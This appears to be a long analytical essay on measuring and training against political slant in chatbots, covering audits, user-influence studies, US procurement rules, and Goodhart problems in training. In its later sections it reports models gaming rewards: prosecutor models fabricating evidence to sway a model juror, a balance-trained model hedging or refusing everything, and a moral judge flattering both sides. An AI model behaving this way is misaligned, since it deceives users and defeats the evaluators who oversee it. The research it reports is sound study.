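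To test a grader for slant, an evaluator can take 200 pairs of equally good left-wing and right-wing essays, weaken the left-wing essay in 100 pairs and the right-wing essay in the other 100, and count how many pairs of each kind the grader fails. If it fails 80 of the pairs with a weakened left-wing essay but only 60 of those with a weakened right-wing essay, it is more lenient when the right-wing essay is the worse one. She has to weaken both sides' essays equally, for instance by deleting the strongest piece of evidence each time.

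### Why a model can pass one audit and fail another

GPT-5 did well on OpenAI's test, although in mid-2025 Americans had considered OpenAI's models the most slanted. Newer models show a similar mismatch. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43 per cent of the time and both sides 47 per cent, and never gave only the right-leaning view. Yet earlier Claude models had scored about 95 per cent for even-handedness.

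These results would be compatible even if the audits had tested the same version. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot for the case for a rent cap, and a landlord asks it for the case against. It writes two excellent essays and passes Paired Prompts. Someone else asks whether her city should adopt a cap, and the chatbot says yes. OpenAI's rubric would penalise that answer as a personal opinion, and readers would probably see it as left-leaning. A chatbot that answered every such question with a balanced summary but wrote better essays for tenants than for landlords would get the opposite results. An audit should therefore cover what the model writes both when people ask for one side and when they don't. Before comparing two audits, an evaluator should check that they tested the same version with the same instructions.

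### What slant does to users

Fisher and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's slant affects people in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). About 300 American Democrats and Republicans formed opinions on little-known political topics and divided a city's spare money among public services. They could discuss the tasks with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to lean liberal, lean conservative or do neither. People who talked to a slanted chatbot moved toward its side, even when they belonged to the other party. Those who knew more about AI seemed somewhat less affected, but the relationship was weak. An ordinary chatbot's slant on abortion probably has a smaller effect in a single conversation, because the researchers slanted these chatbots deliberately and chose topics on which people had few fixed opinions.

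Suspicion of bias has its own effect. Before the conversation with ChatGPT, DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned 2,144 Americans, who each held one of the six economic views, to four groups. One group saw no warning, and another read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. The other two read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. For one of these two, the warning also described the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed him with a politician from that party.

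Agreement with the "misconception" fell by 1.20 points on a 0 to 4 scale without a warning, but by only 0.86 points after the strongest warning, which is 28 per cent less (confidence interval 16 to 40), and by 0.93 after the milder partisan one. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent. The general warning made no detectable difference. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so they weren't simply ignoring the chatbot.

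The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, so the experiment measures the effect of suspicion, whether or not it is justified. Suspicion helps people if the chatbot is slanted, but if it isn't, they lose some of the benefit of accurate corrections. A developer whose model is slanted on a few contested questions may therefore also lose users' trust on factual ones.

### Whether neutrality is possible

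Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. Some critics go further and argue that neutrality is itself a position. A chatbot that stays midway between the parties has to move when they do. If they stand at 3 and 7 on a 10-point scale and the second moves to 9, the middle shifts from 5 to 6, even if nobody has produced a new argument. A chatbot that gives both sides equal space treats them as equally worth hearing, but some disputes are about whether they are. Agonists such as Mouffe would also object to its calm tone.

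Applying the same rule to both sides can also have unequal effects. Costello and colleagues' accuracy rule, for example, weakened the conspiracy-promoting chatbot far more than the debunking one. Few people would call that rule unfair, which suggests that designers shouldn't demand neutral effects. But a designer who prefers neutral rules still has to specify which rules to use.

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher and colleagues accept that no system can be fully neutral but argue, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality comes in degrees. This seems right. Nobody can write a perfectly neutral summary of the abortion debate, but readers on both sides can tell a fair attempt from a campaign leaflet. So a designer can try to reduce the influence of her views without claiming to have removed it.

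The easiest first step is to publish the choices. Anthropic released its prompts and its instructions to graders, so a critic can delete a topic, reword a request or change the grader and recalculate the scores. OpenAI published its definitions, some examples and a simplified version of its grader's instructions, which let a critic do less of this. Publication makes a target fairer only if somebody checks it and the developer responds.

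Another reply is to have each side write and grade its own items. Supporters and opponents of a rent cap each write 50 requests they would actually make, then grade how well the chatbot served them. Suppose supporters are satisfied with 90 per cent of one version's answers and opponents with 60 per cent. For a second version, the figures are 74 and 72 per cent. The first version has the higher average, 75 against 73. If the developer scores each version by its less satisfied side, the second scores higher, 72 against 60. Under this rule, she can't make up for serving opponents poorly by serving supporters very well.

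It also gives each side a reason to mark the chatbot down, since low grades would move its answers toward their views. The evaluator can mix in unlabeled answers written by the graders' own side and see whether those get low marks too. She still has to decide who belongs to each side and how many sides there are.

Developers can also let users choose how a model answers. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings for tone and style that the company says don't change the facts. A wider choice would let people pick a conservative or a socialist adviser. Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, thinks competition between models with different views could be healthy, but could also leave a few billionaires in control of what people read. Letting users choose respects those who know what they want. But many people never change a default setting, so most users will still get the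 designer's default, and those who do choose may pick whichever adviser agrees with them. Westwood and colleagues found that instructing models to be neutral reduced their perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and made users more satisfied. That suggests many people would accept a fairer default.

### A target set by a government

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, sets out both principles. "Truth-seeking" models answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality"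 means that models don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas", and that developers don't intentionally encode partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The executive order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, but the memo leaves that example out. A Democratic administration could have written the same rule with a different example. Hall objected that the order gave no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, or on how to avoid government censorship. The memo addresses part of this objection by saying that agencies may request evidence such as tests with paired prompts. They may also request the instructions that tell a model how to respond when information is incomplete or open to interpretation. However, the memo sets no pass mark and gives no list of topics to test.

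The memo forbids only *intentional* encoding, but a slant can easily arise by accident. Tillson made a similar point about teachers, who can steer a class with a nod or an unchallenged remark, even without meaning to. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) contains a contract clause that applies to a system's behaviour rather than its designer's intent. By default, an AI system may not systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for this, with prompt pairs where feasible, on test suites that the government defines or approves. If they fail to correct a problem, the department can withhold payment or pursue termination.

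Read literally, this clause conflicts with truth-seeking, because a model that tells people vaccines don't cause autism disfavours a viewpoint. Officials will presumably make an exception for settled questions, but then they have to decide which questions are settled. The department also controls the test suites, which gives it a say over the sides and the wording, and its contractors have money at stake.

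Technology companies objected when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed contract terms of its own. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still complained about the principles in comments on the revised draft, Will (2026) reported in August in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. A trade group that represents Microsoft and OpenAI called the standards vague and wanted contractors to be required to make only commercially reasonable efforts, according to 商傳媒.

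The GSA then dropped most references to the principles. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* describes the new version, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the government keeps the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that this phrase could mean very different things to different people.

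The Pentagon took the opposite approach a few days later. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported on 23 October that the department had issued guidance to support both principles. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, the guidance includes template contract language and gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that appears to break the rules. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording. The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it. Until then, a company that sells one model to three agencies could have to meet three different definitions of neutrality.

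## Choosing targets, testing them and deciding whether to train on them

A developer can try to stay out of these disputes by setting no target for how conversations affect users. The chatbot would answer accurately and let users make up their own minds. Anthropic's published character traits for Claude come close to this position. In character training, the company writes first-person descriptions of how the model should behave, then uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that fit them more closely. One trait includes the sentence "I believe it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives."

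There is a good case for this restraint. Teachers, journalists and friends influence people in different directions, so their mistakes partly cancel out. A company whose chatbot talks with hundreds of millions of people could push them all the same way, and if the company chose a bad target, the chatbot would repeat the mistake in every conversation.

But a chatbot can't answer Ana's questions about rent caps without influencing her. It has to decide which study to mention first, and whether to bring up landlords' rights when she asked only about building. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had thousands of Americans discuss policy proposals with ordinary models that had no instructions to persuade. Of those who discussed US political issues, 44 per cent said the conversation had changed their views. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*,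 Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt write, "We cannot avoid AI influence." They add that a model rewarded for leaving views unchanged might learn to prevent people from changing their minds even when they want to.

If a developer chooses no target, whatever else she rewards will determine the effect on users. If she keeps the version that users rate highest, it may well flatter them. The traits Anthropic sets for Claude are also a target, though for what Claude writes rather than for its effect on people. One of them commits Claude to respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints", which is a substantive position on how to discuss social change. A user who is wrong about her opponents but doesn't ask about them is more likely to stay wrong if the chatbot avoids challenging her.

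Someone who favours having no target can reply that foreseeing an effect is different from aiming at it. A librarian knows that the books she recommends will change some readers' minds, but that needn't be her aim. This is a reasonable argument against rewarding a chatbot for its effects on people, but not against finding out what those effects are.

### Auditing, constraining and maximising

A developer can use the same measure in three ways. In an audit, she measures the finished chatbot but doesn't train on the result. If the measure is a constraint, she has to keep it above a minimum but gets no credit for going higher. If it is an objective, she tries to make it as large as possible.

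Suppose she has three versions of her rent-cap chatbot. The first column of figures shows how much each improves users' understanding of the other side, in standard deviations.

| Version | Gain in understanding | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 97% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 88% |

If understanding is her only objective, she chooses version 3. If she also requires at least 93 per cent of claims to be accurate, she chooses version 2. If she uses both measures only for auditing, she might release any of the three for another reason, such as cost, but she would know how it scored on both.

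Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, write a constraint of this kind as

$$\text{maximise } J(\tau)\quad\text{while}\quad L(\tau)\ge L_0,$$

where $\tau$ is the series of messages the model sends, $J$ is the quantity the developer wants more of, $L$ scores how acceptable the messages are, and $L_0$ is the floor. In training, they used penalties, which are weaker because the model can make up for a penalty by doing better on the objective. If the developer subtracts 0.02 for each percentage point of inaccurate claims, the three versions score 0.14, 0.23 and 0.26, so version 3 still wins. Version 2 wins only if the penalty is above 0.025.

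*DeliberationBench* is an audit that compares how people's opinions changed after conversations with AI with how opinions changed in earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. Across proposals, the two tended to move in the same direction. Hewitt and colleagues say developers shouldn't train a model to match the polls, because a chatbot might depart from a poll by informing people better, or might move people in the same direction as the poll by using bad arguments. They treat a correlation of zero or below as a reason to investigate, and don't claim that a perfect correlation would be best.

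An audit can become an objective if the developer repeats it often enough. Suppose she tests 50 equally good versions, and the audit has a random error of 0.08 standard deviations. The version that scores best will seem about 0.18 standard deviations better than average by luck. She should test that version again on new people before believing the figure.

Factual accuracy seems to work best as a constraint, because few users would accept more false claims to gain something else. Changes in users' opinions and in their warmth toward opponents are better left to an audit, since neither direction of change is good in itself. Users' understanding of their opponents is a more plausible objective, but a developer first needs to know whether her chatbot improves it.

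### A trial for the rent-cap question

Suppose she wants to compare two versions, A and B. She recruits 1,500 residents who support a rent cap and 1,500 who oppose one. Within each side, she randomly assigns a third to discuss the cap with A, a third to discuss it with B, and a third to chat with one of the versions about travel. Hewitt and colleagues also used travel for their control group. Half of their topics were about chatbots, so they wanted to rule out that merely talking to one had changed people's views.

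Everyone completes the same tasks before the conversation, just after it and a month later, without notes or AI:

- they give probabilities for factual claims about rent caps, which supporters and opponents have helped choose;
- they write the other side's case, for people on that side to judge;
- they guess what opponents believe and how much opponents differ from each other;
- they respond to an objection they haven't seen before, and graders who don't know which group they were in judge whether they engage with it;
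- they state their own opinion, which she records but doesn't score.

Hewitt and colleagues measured opinions just before and after the conversation. The later round of measurement matters because many of the effects of talking to a chatbot fade within weeks. The claims and objections should be new each time. The developer should publish her analysis plan in advance and try to measure everyone she assigned, including people who quit the conversation. If A annoys opponents of the cap so much that many of them leave, measuring only those who remain will make A look fairer than it is.

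She then subtracts the travel group's average improvement from each other group's and divides the result by the standard deviation of scores before the conversation. An effect of 0.30 means that a group improved, on average, by 0.30 standard deviations more than the people who chatted about travel.

To check that the chatbot doesn't favour one side, she calculates the effects for supporters and opponents separately. This takes many more people than measuring the overall effect. With 500 people from each side in each group, the overall effect has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/1000}\approx0.045$, but the difference between the two sides' effects has a standard error of

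$$\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{500}}\approx0.09.$$

If A improves supporters' understanding by 0.35 and opponents' by 0.15, the gap of 0.20 is just large enough to be unlikely to be luck. A gap of 0.10 could easily be luck, and halving the standard error would take four times as many people. (Adjusting for people's first answers would reduce these errors somewhat.)

She should also check whether opinions shifted overall toward the cap or away from it. An overall shift doesn't prove that the chatbot is slanted, because one side may have started with more false beliefs about the facts. She can repeat the trial on several policies, some where the evidence is awkward for the left and some where it is awkward for the right. If the chatbot moves people left on all of them, it is probably slanted.

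The averages can also hide a change in how widely opinions differ. On the US political issues, the standard deviation of opinions on a 0 to 10 scale had fallen by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls, but it rose by 0.11 in the conversations with AI. That rise wasn't clearly larger than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be telling people what they want to hear, but their data can't confirm this.

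### How the weights decide which system wins

Suppose the trial produces these effects, in standard deviations:

| System | Understanding of opponents | Accuracy about opponents | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If all three measures count equally, A averages 0.15 and B averages 0.167, so B wins. If understanding counts double, A gets

$$\frac{2(0.30)+0.05+0.10}{4}=0.1875$$

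and B gets 0.15, so A wins. More generally, if understanding has a weight of $w$ and the other two have a weight of 1, A wins when $0.30w+0.15>0.10w+0.40$, which means when $w$ is above 1.25. So the developer's choice depends on whether she thinks understanding an opponent's reasons is more than a quarter more important than knowing what opponents believe. The trial can't tell her that.

With equal weights, the result depends on how she divides up the measures. Suppose she adds a quiz about the other side's arguments, and each system does as well on it as on the written task. Two of her four equally weighted measures are now about understanding, so it counts double without anyone having decided that it should, and A wins with 0.1875. The units affect the result too. If people in her sample hardly differ in how accurate they are about opponents, a tiny improvement in accuracy will be many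 standard deviations.

She could instead judge each system by its worst result, which favours B (0.10 against 0.05), but choosing that rule is also a value judgement. If she publishes the effects separately, readers can apply their own weights, although she still has to choose which system to release.

Training a model on a target requires expressing the target as a formula. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to present the range of views that a society considers acceptable. Their reward includes a weighted sum of two scores. The first is the share of a list of reference perspectives that an answer covers, and the second is the share of the answer's own perspectives that are distinct from each other. Suppose the list has five perspectives. An answer that gives five perspectives, including two near-duplicates,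 and covers four from the list scores 0.8 on both. An answer that gives three distinct perspectives, all from the list, scores 0.6 and 1. With equal weights the two answers tie, so a small change in either weight determines which kind the model learns to write.

Their trained model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 37.4 per cent higher in relative terms than OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on an automated test of how well answers covered the list. But a model wrote the perspectives in the underlying dataset and people then reviewed them, so the list may omit views that the model didn't produce and the reviewers didn't think of.

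### What training does to a measure

A measure tends to become less useful once people start aiming for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The ten-question quiz on housing policy is an example, because a chatbot trained to raise the scores could just drill people on the answers.

One way this happens is easy to describe mathematically. Suppose a chatbot's score is $u+e$, where $u$ is how much users really learned and $e$ is everything else that raises the score. If the two are independent and normally distributed, with variances $V_u$ and $V_e$, then a chatbot that scores $s$ points above average has really taught users only

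$$s\,\frac{V_u}{V_u+V_e}$$

points more than average. When the variances are equal, half of the apparent advantage is real. If training discovers new tricks that make $V_e$ nine times as large as $V_u$, only a tenth is real. A measure can therefore work well in an audit, where nobody has looked for tricks, and badly in training.

Wei and colleagues' experiment shows this with attitude change. They trained two small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in real criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to spot. After each of three rounds, a larger model playing the juror reported the probability that it would convict. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

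When the juror's belief started at 0.1, training increased the average shift the smaller model produced in it from 0.49 to 0.86. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Logical arguments also tended to raise the juror's belief, but the reward didn't distinguish between logic and fabrication. Training the models to recognise fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest. The best results came from combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a few good examples and penalties for bad strategies. The juror was a model, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same tricks would work on people.

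The six candidate targets are better than attitude change, but a chatbot could learn to game each of them.

| Target | A cheap way to raise the score | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the facts | Drill users on the claims in the test | Ask about related facts that the developer never used in training |
| Calibration | Talk users into saying 50 per cent to everything | Calculate a Brier score as well |
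| Understanding of opponents | Dictate convincing phrases, or convert the user | Ask for a reply to a new objection, and track the user's own opinion |
| Accuracy about opponents | Recite the survey averages | Ask how much opponents differ, a month later |
| Deliberation | Teach users to call every objection "a serious point" | Check whether they answer the objection |
| Choices that fit the chooser's values | Steer users toward values that suit an easy choice | Compare the choice with the values they reported beforehand |

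These checks work only while the developer keeps them out of the reward. Once the developer adds the new objection or the delayed survey to training, the chatbot can learn to game that check too.

### Training on the approval of experts

Expert ratings would be another of these proxies. If a developer asked professional philosophers to rate a model's moral arguments and rewarded the model for high ratings, it would learn to write arguments that philosophers find persuasive, which may not be the correct ones. Someone can check a mathematical proof that fooled its first readers, but nobody has a comparable way to check an argument about what the son owes his mother, so the philosophers might never discover that the model had misled them.

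One proposed remedy is to penalise the model whenever it wins approval for a provably wrong argument. That might teach it to be less persuasive when it is mistaken. But the developer can apply the penalty only where someone can prove the error, and the model could learn to behave differently on other questions. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* suggests that ethics may be even harder to evaluate than other conceptual research, and so may need particular care.

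Expert ratings seem to contain some useful information. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model fine-tuned to predict how experts rate critiques of arguments. It remained better than the original model when the critiques were reworded, so it wasn't relying only on style. Most of the improvement was in recognising poor critiques, many of them written by models. A judge like this could help a developer filter out bad arguments, but choosing between two good ones is harder. Training a model against the judge will also reward any arguments that exploit the judge's remaining mistakes.

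De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested in *Consistency Is Not Validity* whether a model that argues better also judges better. They took 156 moral dilemmas from four classic works and had a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, write eight answers to each from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model compared the answers in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred. The model was a fairly good judge of argument quality. On a separate set of arguments that people had rated, it gave the same verdict regardless of which argument came first for about two-thirds of the pairs, and in 78.5 per cent of those it chose the argument that people preferred.

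Training made the model more decisive. Reordering the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed its verdict 6.6 per cent of the time, down from 14.3 per cent. But it told both sides of a conflict that they were right almost as often as before (44.0 per cent of the time, down from 45.3), and it accepted users' framing of a problem more often. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. The reward favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other stylistic feature that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tracked.

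The model was small and judged itself, so expert judges might have done better. But it broadly agreed with people about which arguments were good, and rewarding those arguments didn't improve its moral judgement. Anyone who plans to train on expert ratings should check for the same result.

### Attempts to train on these targets

He et al. propose turning their Martingale Score, which measures whether a reasoner's starting belief predicts how that belief will change, into a training objective. They present this partly as a test of the score. If training on it also improves Brier scores, that would be further evidence that the Martingale Score measures good reasoning.

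The test would work well on forecasting questions. If the model improved its Martingale Score by never updating its beliefs, the Brier score would show that its forecasts hadn't improved. This check wouldn't be available for a question such as whether rent caps are fair, which has no Brier score.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models for a related property. When a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly and can see its earlier answers, its probabilities drift at first and then settle. They reduced the early drift by fine-tuning, without lowering accuracy. But the questions had correct answers, and the models were reacting to their own previous answers rather than to arguments.

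Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt on political questions in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They gave a model matching requests about paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and measured whether the model treats both subjects alike in its rhetoric and how directly and substantively it helps. They found that a model trained only on the first measure learns to hedge everything, while one trained only on the second adopts whatever stance the user asks for.

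To prevent the hedging, they multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score. A perfectly balanced refusal then scores zero, whereas a simple average would give it half marks. After training, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent on consistent rhetoric and from 51.6 to 95.1 on helpfulness. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 and 76.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training and GPT-5.5 afterwards, so the gains don't just reflect how one model scores answers.

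The balance score still depends on a choice about where the middle is. For each topic, Gemini wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and the model got the highest reward for an answer halfway between them. If Gemini's left-leaning answers were more extreme than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint would be left of centre.

All of these experiments rewarded what a model wrote. No published experiment seems to have trained a chatbot on what people could do after talking to it, such as state an opponent's case or estimate what opponents believe.

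Cost is probably one reason. Phan and colleagues used roughly 1,000 training prompts. Testing eight replies to each of 1,000 prompts, with a different person spending ten minutes in conversation for each reply, would require 8,000 people, more than 1,300 hours of conversation and a month's wait for the delayed measures. Simulated users would be much cheaper. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to use them to screen new models and to run an experiment with people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. That is sensible for an audit, but in training a chatbot could learn whatever works on the simulated users, as the Old Bailey prosecutors did with their juror.

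A developer who wants to go further can start with a mild form of optimisation, such as having the chatbot draft several replies and send the one that a model predicts will teach the user most. She should also keep at least one measure out of training that is quite different from those she trains on. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an experiment that used Anthropic's Paired Prompts as the test and trained on 3,240 new prompt pairs in the same categories and kinds of task. Success on a test so similar to the training data wouldn't show that a model is even-handed with other kinds of request.

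For the rent-cap chatbot, she could train on how well users state the other side's case just after the conversation, and use the texts they write a month later only for testing. If the immediate gain rises from 0.30 to 0.60 standard deviations and the delayed gain from 0.20 to 0.35, users are probably learning something that lasts. If the immediate gain keeps rising after that but the delayed gain doesn't, she should stop training and go back to the last version that improved both.
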